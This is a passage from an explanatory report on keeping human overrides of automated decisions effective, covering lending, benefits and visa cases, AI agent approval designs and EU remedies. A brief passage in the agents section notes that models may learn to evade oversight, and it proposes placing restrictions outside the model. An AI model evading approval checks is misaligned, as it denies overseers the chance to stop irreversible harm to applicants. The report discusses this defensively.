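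There is also some evidence that training helps. In the experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status before reading the CVs made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit common stereotypes. It is less clear whether the test made them better at noticing biased recommendations. The trial with 44 doctors shows that 20 hours of training isn't complete protection, but the trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the damage.

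The evidence for better interfaces is stronger. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 doctors, again put errors into three of six recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings from three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

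A traffic-light indicator works only if the system behind it can detect the error. Three more models given the same credit file would process the same wrong debt and might well show green. For that kind of error, a better interface would display the date of birth on the debt record next to the applicant's.

Selective review gives reviewers fewer cases and more time for each. A case study of lending by HIIG, a Berlin research institute, finds that human judgement is particularly important in ambiguous cases. In the 2026 meta-analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation. Choosing which cases to review is difficult because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong refusal.

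### Why a duty of "awareness" is hard to enforce

Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to display a warning. A pop-up that reads "This system can make mistakes" would be easy to add, but the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment still discriminated after a more specific warning.

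Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning about automation bias shouldn't be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. A regulator would then have to establish whether the measure worked. But awareness is a state of mind, and an officer who is aware of automation bias can still give in to it when tired. It would be more practical to check whether the bias affected decisions.

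That is hard to prove too. One wrong confirmation isn't enough, since the officer may have had another reason for it, and repeating the process as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine what reviewers were told and check time stamps for signs of inattention. A court would probably not need a psychologist to recognize inattention if an officer had confirmed 60 refusals in ten minutes.

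The court would also need to know what the right decision was, which is sometimes disputed. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which a provider considers its recruitment system fair if it selects women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The system invites four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer who accepts this result may have relied too much on the system, or may have looked at the candidates and found the selection fair. EU discrimination law doesn't treat the provider's threshold as decisive.

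The Act also names only one bias, automation bias. A cautious provider could design its system to make reviewers doubt every output, which would lead them to reject more correct ones. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including research on algorithm aversion.

### What an override rate can and can't show

The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change. Banks can calculate it easily, but it mixes up three things:

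override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of outputs that are wrong, d is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and f is the share of correct outputs that reviewers change. Three hypothetical banks each review 1,000 refusals and override 20 (2%).

| | Wrong refusals before review | Wrong refusals caught | Correct refusals wrongly changed | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
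| Accurate system, attentive reviewers | 20 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| Poor system, passive reviewers | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Accurate system, poor judgement | 20 | 2 | 18 | 36 |

The third bank would make fewer mistakes without its reviewers. A regulator who saw only the 2% couldn't tell the banks apart.

A high override rate is just as ambiguous as a low one. The police units that screen air passengers discard most of their software's hits, but this doesn't show that they pass on the right ones. Green adds that some official guidance treats too much agreement with the software as a sign that a decision is really automated. A bank could satisfy such a test by having its officers overturn a few refusals at random.

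Figures from real workplaces would still be a useful starting point, and Wilson, Swana and colleagues call for surveys of how often people override AI in practice.

### Tests that tell reviewers apart

The most direct test is to plant errors, as in the trials with doctors. A bank would create fictitious applications, put a mistake in some of them, such as a debt with the wrong date of birth, and mix them into the normal queue. The share of these mistakes that reviewers catch estimates d. The bank also needs fictitious files with correct refusals to estimate f, because otherwise a reviewer who overturned every refusal would get a perfect score.

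A small test gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 46% and 74%. If they catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%. The bank shouldn't plant too many errors at once, because reviewers who suddenly see many errors will pay more attention than usual. If one file in 50 contains a planted error and staff review 560 files a day, testing 200 errors takes about 18 working days. The result applies only to the kinds of error the bank thought to plant.

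In a blind second review, another officer decides a random sample of real applications without seeing the score or the first officer's decision. Suppose officers who saw the score confirmed 98% of the refusals, while the blind reviewers would have refused only 85% of the same applicants. The gap suggests that the score influences the officers, but not that it misleads them. The blind reviewers may be wrong, so someone has to investigate the cases where the two officers disagree. Blind review will probably miss errors in the credit record itself, such as someone else's debt, because both officers rely on the same record.

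Appeals can reveal that kind of error because the applicant brings new information, but few people appeal. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 people, 300 appeal and 150 win because the refusal was wrong. The bank then knows that at least 1.5% of its refusals were wrong, but it can't conclude that half were just because half of the appeals succeeded. It could learn more by contacting a random sample of those who didn't appeal and asking them to check the data it used. A low success rate doesn't prove that the refusals were accurate, because the people who decide appeals may also be passive.

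Repayment records can't replace these tests, because they show which approved borrowers failed to pay but not which rejected applicants would have paid. Officers who learn only from these records will therefore hardly ever find out that they wrongly rejected someone.

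## Designs that keep an override possible

Reviewers can only prevent harm that has not yet happened, and how much time they get depends largely on how the provider and deployer arrange the steps between an output and its effect. There are six main designs, and a deployer can combine them.

### Hold adverse outputs until a person confirms them

The software produces a refusal, a suspension or an alert, but none of these takes effect until an employee confirms it. Requiring confirmation mainly protects people who already have something to lose, such as a courier with an account or a parent receiving child benefit.

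The main cost is staff. The bank with 1,000 refusals a day would need 15 reviewers instead of 8 to confirm them all at six minutes each. It could instead hold only the refusals that might cause an irreversible loss. If the application form asked when the applicant needs the money, and 100 of the 1,000 refused applicants needed it within two weeks, the eight reviewers could spend half an hour on each of these cases and have six hours left between them.

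A hold fails if reviewers have so many files that they confirm decisions without reading them. It also needs a time limit, so that people aren't left waiting indefinitely for an approval, and a rule for cases that nobody has reviewed by then, such as passing them to a manager. If the software sends the refusal when the time runs out, the decision takes effect without the human review that the hold was meant to ensure.

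### Automate approvals and send refusals to people

Software can approve clear cases by itself and leave the rest to employees, who decide without seeing a proposed refusal. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, already does this. Its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes a tool that approves the eligibility of routine visitor applications and sends the others to officers, who still approve most of them. The tool never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal. An officer does the security checks, makes the final decision and can overturn the tool's approval.

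A software error therefore cannot directly cause a refusal, but it can cause a wrong approval. That can be expensive for a bank, because the Consumer Credit Directive generally stops it from cancelling a loan it approved by mistake. The bank also needs enough staff to decide every case the software doesn't approve.

The software cannot refuse applicants, but it still affects them by influencing how long they wait. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the official impact assessment of a similar Canadian system for visitor visas with applicants' posts on Reddit. The assessment rates the impact as moderate and reversible. Applicants wrote about job offers, weddings and a pregnancy that depended on the timing of a visa, and one said that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. The posts can't show that the software caused any of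 these delays, but they show that waiting can itself be harmful.

Sorting cases may also influence officers. According to Das and colleagues, officers don't see the system's analysis, which should limit automation bias. But an officer who knows that the software approves routine cases can guess that a file sent for full review wasn't routine.

In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each application. Moayyed argues that officers look for reasons to refuse a file once the system has flagged it as high-risk. This is hard to verify, because Moayyed has seen officers' notes mention such a risk only a handful of times in thousands of cases. A deployer could keep officers from assuming that every file they receive is high-risk by also sending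 them some randomly chosen routine files.

### Delay the effect and tell the person

The deployer tells the person affected what it has decided and why, then waits a fixed period before acting. HMRC did this when it restarted its child benefit checks, giving parents a month to reply. In the mortgage case, the bank would write to the woman on Monday that it intended to refuse her because of a €14,000 debt, and ask her to reply by Wednesday. She could then point out the mistake before the refusal took effect.

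Notifying people also lets reviewers focus on disputed cases. If 80 of the 1,000 people reply and each reply takes 15 minutes to check, the bank needs 20 hours of work a day instead of 100. But someone who doesn't reply may be ill, abroad or unable to understand the letter. The delay only postpones the harm for that person, unless an employee checks the case anyway.

The waiting period can also be too long. Someone who needs a loan by Friday cannot wait two weeks, so applicants must be able to ask for a faster decision. Notice also warns wrongdoers. A thief who learns that the bank will block an account can empty it before the block takes effect.

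### Make the effect provisional or partial

A bank can limit transfers to €500 a day, or allow only payments to people the customer has paid before, instead of closing the account. A delivery platform that suspects a courier of stealing cash can withhold cash orders and let the courier deliver prepaid ones. A wrong output then does less damage, and a reviewer has more time to correct it.

However, when the system's output is correct, a limit prevents less theft than a full block. Under a daily limit of €500, a thief can still take €1,000 in two days. The limit also has to fit the customer, since someone who owes €900 in rent that afternoon is hardly better off than under a full block.

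Some decisions can't be partly carried out. An airline either lets a passenger board or doesn't, and a lender may not pay out part of a loan while it checks whether the borrower can repay. But the lender can make a refusal provisional by keeping the application open and honouring the offered interest rate for two weeks.

Provisional measures also tend to last. A limit should therefore expire on a set date unless an employee has examined the case and renewed it. Otherwise the bank has no reason to review the case quickly, and the customer has to keep asking for a review.

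### Undo the output everywhere it went

An undo function has to exist before the decision takes effect. In *CoAgent* (2026), a design for AI agents that work on the same systems, the software saves whatever it would need to reverse each action, carries the action out, and keeps a script ready to restore the earlier state. Similarly, a bank could save the interest rate and the property valuation before it refuses a loan, and list every organisation that receives the result.

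Restoring an old state can destroy newer work. Waghmare and Sufi tested ways of undoing an AI agent's edit to a file that someone else had changed afterwards. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's changes every time. A more selective method kept those changes if the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file for a person to sort out if both edits were on the same line. Similarly, resetting a customer's record to Monday's version would delete the new address she gave on Tuesday.

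The correction also has to reach every recipient. The bank should ask each one to confirm receipt and to say whether it has made its own decision in the meantime. A similar check wouldn't have restored Rahinah Ibrahim's visa, but it would have shown officials that the visa office needed to look at her case again.

Reversing an automated decision after it takes effect is difficult without good records. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with long-term memory, finds that very few can reverse the decisions that followed from a bad record, and that reversing effects outside the system is rarer still. If an agent doesn't log which record led to which action, nobody can later find the actions to repair. A credit agency that deletes a false debt has the same problem if it doesn't know which lenders used the false record. But detailed logs also mean keeping more personal data for longer.

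An undo button can also give false reassurance. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes that the screen clearly mark effects the software cannot reverse. An employee who cancels the mortgage refusal would then see that this reopens the application but doesn't recover the flat.

### Stop the system in a safe state

When a bank stops a faulty scoring system, its customers still need decisions. Gaube and colleagues give the example of air traffic control, which nobody can pause because aircraft are already in the air. Controllers can disable a faulty AI function and return to manual procedures, or the organisation can switch to a backup system. The safe state is therefore a slower service that keeps running.

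The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires federal agencies to have continuity plans in case a higher-impact decision system becomes unavailable. Such a plan at a bank would have to cover cases at different stages.

| Case when the system stops | What the bank should do |
|---|---|
| No output yet | Decide by hand, earliest deadline first |
| Refusal produced but not sent | Keep it back and review it |
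| Refusal sent, deadline still ahead | Contact the applicant and review it immediately |
| Refusal sent, deadline passed | Correct the records and consider compensation |

Refusals already sent are easy to forget, because the bank's software shows them as closed.

This design requires enough employees who can still decide cases without the software. Eight people who normally check refusals can't assess several thousand new applications a day. If the fault clearly affects only refusals, the bank can stop automatic refusals and let automatic approvals continue. It could also test its plan in advance by working without the system for a day.

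### Which default is safe

Each design needs a default for what happens to a case until someone reviews it. Delaying a loan refusal until review does little harm, because the bank hasn't paid out any money. Delaying a fraud block lets the payment through, possibly irreversibly, and delaying a security alert may let a dangerous passenger board. In those two cases, it is usually safer to act first and review within minutes.

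A simple comparison makes this more precise. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, W the loss when a wrong output takes effect before review, and D the loss when a correct output has to wait. Holding the output is better if

p × W > (1 − p) × D, which is the same as p > D / (D + W).

The table applies this to invented amounts.

| Output | Loss if a correct output waits (D) | Loss if a wrong output takes effect (W) | Hold if more than this share is wrong |
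|---|---|---|---|
| Loan refusal for a homebuyer | €5 | €10,000 | 0.05% |
| Suspension of a family benefit | €30 | €200 | 13% |
| Block on an ordinary €5,000 transfer | €5,000 | €50 | 99% |
| Block on a €5,000 deposit for a flat | €5,000 | €10,000 | 33% |

If 5% of the bank's refusals are wrong, it should clearly hold refusals for homebuyers before they take effect, though this helps only if someone reviews them before the deadline. The last two rows could involve the same fraud system. If 80% of that system's blocks are false alarms, it should still block the ordinary transfer at once but let the deposit through. In both cases, phoning the customer before the payment leaves would be better than blocking the payment or letting it through.

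The result depends on whose losses count. A bank that counts only its own losses would put W close to zero in every row, because the customer bears nearly all of it. Some losses, such as a missed funeral, also have no sensible price. Nannini and colleagues want the documentation of AI agents to describe the consequences of taking an action and of not taking it, including any time pressure. That would at least make the provider state both sides of the comparison.

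### AI agents that act on their own

An AI recruitment agent may read CVs, rank candidates, book interviews and send rejections within minutes, and nobody can take back an email once the candidate has read it.

Nannini and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that reviewing irreversible actions afterwards isn't enough if the provider's risk assessment finds the remaining risk unacceptable. In that case, they think Article 14 of the AI Act requires ways to intervene in real time, namely confirmation before high-impact actions, undo where technically feasible, and limits on automation that the deployer can adjust. If the remaining risk is acceptable, they see no duty to approve actions in advance, except for remote biometric identification. This supports the narrower reading of Article 14, which requires a realistic chance to act before foreseeable irreversible harm.

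A model may have learned in training to evade oversight, so telling the agent to ask for approval before it acts isn't a reliable safeguard. Nannini and colleagues therefore want the restriction placed outside the model. For example, the email tool itself should block any rejection that no person has approved.

They also propose that an agent should continue with steps that don't depend on a held action. While a rejection waits for approval, the agent could answer other candidates' questions and prepare interview notes. It would suspend only the steps that use the held action's result, and check those again against current information before carrying them out. If the whole process stopped every time the agent asked for approval, a company would soon be tempted to have it ask less often.

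However, the proposal would let the agent fill the last interview slot while one candidate's rejection is on hold, because booking the slot doesn't use any data from the rejection. If the reviewer then decides that the candidate deserves an interview, no slot is left. The agent should therefore also hold back anything an override would need, such as a slot, a budget or a vacancy.

### Choosing which actions need approval

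Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes, each with a default. The recruitment examples in the table are invented.

| Class | Default | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Act | Read a CV |
| Restorable | Act, then notify | Move a candidate to another internal list |
| Compensable at a known cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Book a refundable train ticket |
| Hard to recover | Ask each time | Lock a candidate's account |
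| Irreversible | Never act alone | Send a rejection |

In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which people supervise web agents, the agent needs approval when it is unsure and before it does anything irreversible or potentially harmful, such as submitting a form, sending an email or buying something. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), how far a task can be rolled back depends on the agent's tools, so a deployer can work this out before the agent starts.

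The right class for a tool is often debatable. When one of the researchers behind the five classes used AI help to rate 148 tools, only 75 ratings matched the project's draft list. Most of the others were stricter than the list.

When people are asked for approval too often, they click "approve" without thinking, which *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls approval fatigue. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs. The rules would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, and only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without one.

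Asking for approval only before irreversible actions would be much less work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents using its models and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and almost half of them were in software engineering, where restoring an old version is relatively easy. An agent that writes to job applicants would take irreversible actions far more often.

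Anthropic also found that experienced users of its coding agent approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more. They let it run without any approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, and interrupted it in 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Relying on interruption can work well for a programmer who watches the agent and knows what the result should look like, but a rejected applicant can't see the agent at work or interrupt it.

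*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the amount of review as a question of cost. If errors don't spread, a company should review every action when the expected harm from an unreviewed one exceeds the cost of review, and none when it doesn't. If errors do spread from one unreviewed action to the next, some review pays even when each action is fairly harmless. The best share to leave unreviewed can then be

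a* = (c − h) / (2βh),

where c is the cost of reviewing an action, h the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and β how strongly errors spread. In one example, the harm is a third of the review cost and the best share is 78%, so people would review about a fifth of the actions. But an average can hide the one rejection among a hundred harmless calendar entries. A company should choose that fifth by reversibility and not at random.

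Several agents may also need answers from the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models the losses from delay, from interrupting someone and from the time it takes to answer. It shows that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because it can continue while it waits. The order in which the person should answer depends on all the questions waiting, so an agent can't set the priority of its own question.

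In simulations, a rule that took this into account cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules. But the model assumes the person always answers correctly, which is optimistic for someone supervising several agents at once.

### Three layers of oversight

A person who approves actions one at a time will often miss a pattern across many of them. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Gaube and colleagues, therefore divides oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, someone corrects or stops a single output before it does harm. In systemic oversight, specialists look at many outputs together and change the system or the way people use it. In compliance oversight, officers enforce legal and contractual duties.

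Their recruitment example is a system that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100%. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores.

- A hiring manager sees a warning about poor sound or transcription errors, and can ignore the score and assess the applicant directly.
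- A technician watches how scores change over time for different groups, and can stop the scoring.
- Compliance officers decide whether a reported problem is unfair to applicants. They can also stop the scoring and suggest solutions.

The warning about sound quality is particularly useful because it appears before anyone rejects the applicant. A company could combine it with a hold, so that no rejection goes out until the manager has watched the recording. But Gaube and colleagues note that managers may miss problems because they have many applicants and little time.

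The technician needs several cases to see a pattern, and by then the company may have rejected dozens of people. The example includes warnings, a stop and suggested fixes, but no step for reopening earlier rejections, so systemic oversight would protect only future applicants. Someone should also be clearly responsible for finding the people affected, because documenting the roles in this example revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

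### What a deployer could record

Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider can't show that oversight worked during use without a record of each action. The record should show whom the system notified, what that person decided and why, and what happened next. With dates added, a deployer could calculate four measures:

- Time to effect: the length of the intervention window, based on the deadline each applicant gives.
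- Time to review: the time from the output to a completed human decision, including any time in a queue.
- Share reviewed before effect: the proportion of all outputs with a possible irreversible effect that someone reviewed in time.
- Share of reversals that restored the person's position: the proportion of cancelled decisions after which the person had what a correct decision would have given them. The bank could ask customers this a month later.

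Suppose a bank refuses 2,000 people with a deadline in three months. Its staff review 500 of these refusals, 400 of them in time. The share reviewed before taking effect is 20%, because the 1,500 unreviewed refusals count too, and leaving them out would raise the reported share to 80%.

The staff reverse 50 refusals, and 20 of those applicants still buy their home on the original terms. The bank's ordinary statistics would show 50 successful overrides, but only 40% of them restored the applicant's position. The bank should calculate this percentage separately for people with urgent deadlines, because including many easily corrected refusals of laptop loans would make it look much better.

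These measures don't show how many errors the reviewers missed, so the bank also needs a test with planted errors. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors and see 20% of refusals before the deadline, they stop only about 12% of wrong refusals in time, assuming wrong refusals are as likely as other refusals to reach them.

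## What the law offers when the override comes too late

The bank refused the home buyer on day 1 and approved her on day 20. Her records are now correct, but she can no longer buy the flat the approval was for. She is also about €9,200 worse off because of the wasted survey, the higher interest rate and the higher price of a similar flat.

The AI Act gives her no right to compensation. It was written on the assumption, set out in its preamble, that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" (European Commission, *Recital 170*). Whether she has an effective remedy depends on the kind of loss and who caused it.

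### An explanation and a complaint

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, as consolidated on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can ask a deployer to explain a decision it based on the output of a high-risk system from Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 doesn't require it to review the decision or pay anything.

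Article 86's right to an explanation applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one. For this reason, its practical impact will probably be limited, according to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. The home buyer can already demand an explanation of an automated refusal under the GDPR, so Article 86 adds little for her. It matters more to someone whose manager dismissed them after reading a software rating, because the GDPR's right may not cover a decision a human really made.

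An explanation can still help after the loss. The Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (Sozialministerium, 2025) points out that people often need one before they can claim compensation or sue. The home buyer can't show that she lost the flat because of a false debt until somebody tells her that the debt lowered her score.

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that complainants need no specific interest in the case. But under the text on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* page, the authority only has to take complaints into account in its surveillance work. Article 85 sets no deadline and doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision. A data protection authority, by contrast, must update a complainant on progress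 within three months and can order a company to correct data.

It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The amending law, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not postpone Articles 85 and 86, so they have formally applied since August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the law did postpone the rules that make a system high-risk. The exemption for older systems also limits how the whole Act applies to their operators, so a bank that never significantly redesigns an older scoring model may never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

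There may also be no authority to receive a complaint. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that several member states had still not appointed one a year after the deadline.

### Compensation under the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR is the home buyer's best chance of compensation. In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union repeated that a claimant under Article 82 must prove an infringement of the GDPR, actual damage, and a causal link between them.

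The infringement is the hardest part of her claim. The credit agency had a false debt on file, and the GDPR requires it to take every reasonable step to keep its data accurate. The bank may answer that it received the score in good faith, and it escapes liability if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. If both companies are responsible for damage from the same processing, each is liable for all the damage, so she could claim the full sum from either.

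Delay can also be an infringement. In *Brillen Rottler*, an optician refused to give a newsletter subscriber a copy of his data, and the judges held that Article 82 covers damage from such a refusal. They reasoned that it must also cover damage from a company's failure to act on a request to correct data. But the agency deleted the debt eight days after the buyer contacted it, well within the GDPR's one-month limit. Unless a court finds that eight days was undue delay, she can claim only for the original error.

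The late approval helps her prove causation. The bank approved the same application as soon as the debt was gone, which is good evidence that it would have done so on day 1. She also has to show that the seller would have gone through with the sale.

Her financial losses are easy to document, but damage doesn't have to be financial. National courts can't require the damage to reach a minimum degree of seriousness, though the claimant must show real damage beyond the infringement itself. heise online's *Job application data breach* reports a 2025 judgment in which the Court of Justice accepted that worry and annoyance can qualify as damage. Awards tend to be small. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg GDPR judgments from EU courts in 2025* describes one of €400, which the EU's General Court made for an unlawful transfer of data to the United States. National Law Review's *Compensation under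 GDPR only damage actually incurred* explains that a court can't add anything to punish the company, because Article 82 is meant to compensate.

Someone can also suffer a serious loss without any infringement. In the wedding example, the Canadian traveller missed the ceremony, but it is hard to say which rule anyone broke, because the data about him were correct and an official cleared the false match within the legal deadline.

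### Contracts and public authorities

If a platform wrongly suspends a courier for three weeks, the courier can sue for breach of contract. A courier who usually earns €600 a week after expenses would claim about €1,800. The platform will probably point to a contract term that lets it suspend accounts on suspicion, and the court then has to decide whether the term is fair and whether there were grounds for suspicion.

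The home buyer has a weaker contract claim because the bank never agreed to lend to her. Some legal systems, including Germany's, require companies to take reasonable care of the other side's interests during negotiations, but a bank generally remains free to refuse a loan. The traveller has a contract with the airline, but the EU's air passenger rules give no compensation for denied boarding if the airline had reasonable grounds, such as inadequate travel documents.

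People harmed by a public authority can ask it to reconsider and then go to an administrative court. A judge who annuls the decision doesn't necessarily award damages. In the Netherlands, an annulment usually settles that the authority acted unlawfully, but the claimant still has to prove the loss. German law generally also requires that an official was at fault. It excludes compensation if the person carelessly failed to use a legal remedy that would have averted the loss, so someone who waits for the final ruling before acting may get no compensation.

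### Two directives that leave the gap open

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who sue over harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* recounts, the Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and no successor is planned. Under the directive, the home buyer would still have had to prove fault, but she could have obtained the bank's records more easily.

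The new Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) covers software and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove fault. Courts may presume the defect and the causal link when the technology makes them excessively difficult to prove.

But liability covers only death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property not used exclusively for work; and the destruction or corruption of private data. According to the preamble, purely economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination don't by themselves trigger liability.

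The directive therefore doesn't cover a refused loan or a missed flight. It does cover the harm to an applicant who developed clinical depression after losing a home. But she would still have to show that the scoring software lacked the safety people can expect of it, and a court may well doubt that such safety includes protecting an applicant's mental health. The directive will be far more useful to someone injured by a faulty insulin pump.

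### Asking a court to act before the loss

A court order is the only one of these remedies that can arrive in time. Under EU law, national courts must be able to grant interim relief to protect EU rights. The judge usually asks whether the case is urgent and whether the claimant is likely to be right.

Some procedures are fast enough to help when there is little time to intervene. A French administrative judge has 48 hours to rule when a public body's interference with a fundamental freedom is serious and manifestly unlawful. In Germany, the affected person can automatically suspend a burdensome administrative decision by objecting to it, though there are many exceptions. In the Netherlands, an objection generally doesn't suspend the decision, so the person has to ask a judge to suspend it.

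Like a hold, a suspension mainly helps people who want to keep something. For example, a judge might order a platform to reactivate a courier's account until the trial. A judge is unlikely to make a bank pay out €240,000 before a full hearing, because the payment would be hard to reverse if the bank turned out to be right. The buyer could more realistically ask the judge to order the agency to correct the debt, or the bank to reconsider her application by a certain day. She would have to find a lawyer and file the papers while the seller waited.

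The GDPR gives no right to a preventive injunction against a repeated breach, though national law may. The Court of Justice held this in *Quirin Privatbank*, a judgment reproduced by Lexploria, after a bank employee sent a job applicant's salary negotiations to the wrong person. The case didn't concern interim orders, so it doesn't settle whether they are available.

Article 18 of the GDPR offers a cheaper remedy. Someone who disputes the accuracy of their data can require the company to stop using that data for most purposes while it checks. If the buyer had invoked this right on day 5, the agency should have kept the disputed debt out of any new score. This wouldn't have reversed the first refusal, but it could have helped her at another bank before day 14.

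### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, all these routes failed thousands of families for years. The government pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and settles the final amount later. From about 2005 to 2019, the tax authority wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters or demanded far more back than was reasonable. A parliamentary committee published its findings in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

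Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the self-learning model that the tax authority used from 2013 to select applications for checks. The model learned from earlier correct and incorrect applications and gave each new application a risk score. An official then examined the applications with the highest scores, without being told why they had scored high. The Dutch data protection authority found that, from March 2016 to October 2018, the model also used Dutch nationality, or the lack of it, as a factor.

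Other parents came under suspicion without being scored. A team of officials investigated childcare agencies for organised fraud and stopped payments to the parents who used them, before examining each family's case. In the best-known investigation, the team stopped payments to about 300 families this way in 2014.

The recovery demands did the most damage. If a parent received €12,000 in a year and should have paid €3,000 towards the childcare herself, but could prove only €2,000, the tax authority would demand the whole €12,000 back. It believed the law required this, and the highest administrative court agreed until October 2019. Officials also refused normal repayment plans to parents they considered grossly negligent or dishonest.

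| Step | Who or what decided |
|---|---|
| Selecting individual applications for a check | The model, from 2013 |
| Selecting all the parents at a childcare agency | Officials |
| Stopping payments during a group investigation | Officials |
| Reclaiming a full year's benefit over a small gap | Officials, with the approval of judges |
| Refusing a repayment plan | Officials |
| Rejecting objections and appeals | Officials and judges |

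The algorithm therefore did not ruin these families by itself. Even a perfectly accurate model would have sent the parent with the missing €1,000 to an official, who would have reclaimed €12,000. The model did influence which families faced that rule, and its use of nationality made the selection discriminatory. People also reviewed cases at every stage, but human review doesn't change the outcome when reviewers apply a harsh rule as written.

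The state has since recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims. Each receives at least €30,000, and parents with larger losses can claim more. The state also cancelled many of their public debts, paid off many private ones and created a separate payment for their children. The families from the 2014 investigation waited about five years for their first compensation.

Money could replace the benefits and clear the debts, but parents had also lost homes, jobs and relationships. Statistics Netherlands found that the authorities had placed 1,115 children of affected parents outside the home between 2015 and 2020, and no payment can give these families back the time they spent apart. The count doesn't show how many of these placements the debts caused, and it would be very difficult to establish whether they caused the placement in any one family.

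Parents could object and appeal, but these ordinary remedies failed because the judges accepted the rule that caused the harm. Compensating the parents took a change in the case law, a parliamentary inquiry and special legislation.

### What regulators can do

The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its unlawful use of nationality, and €3.7 million in 2022 for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Both fines went from one part of the state to another, and the parents received none of the money.

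Fines under Article 99 of the AI Act will not go to the victims either. A provider or deployer that breaches its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and mid-sized companies the limit is the lower figure, so one with a turnover of €100 million would pay at most €3 million. Each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined. But regulators must consider what a company did to reduce the harm to affected people, which gives a bank some reason to compensate its customers before it is fined.

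Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and to inform deployers, according to the text on activeMind.legal's *Article 20* page. Future of Life Institute's *Article 20* page gives December 2027 as the starting date for Annex III systems. Article 20 protects future applicants, but neither it nor the deployer's duty to suspend use requires anyone to find the people already refused.

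Providers must also report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system for harmful patterns. The Act's definition of a serious incident (reproduced by Springlex) includes infringements of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so it could cover a false debt that leads to a refusal. It is unclear how serious such an infringement must be, and the Commission has not published its final guidance.

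The deadlines on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page would be too long for the home buyer, who had to meet the seller's deadline on day 14. Suppose the provider learns of the error on day 4. It normally has 15 days to report it, until day 19, and the authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, until day 26. But if the report shows that the same error affects hundreds of files, the provider can prevent many other wrong refusals.

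### Who may order a stop

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that lawmakers think too much about stop buttons and too little about who may press them. Perez's simplest example is a man who was caught at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026 and died ten days later. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed a marked stop button without pressing it.

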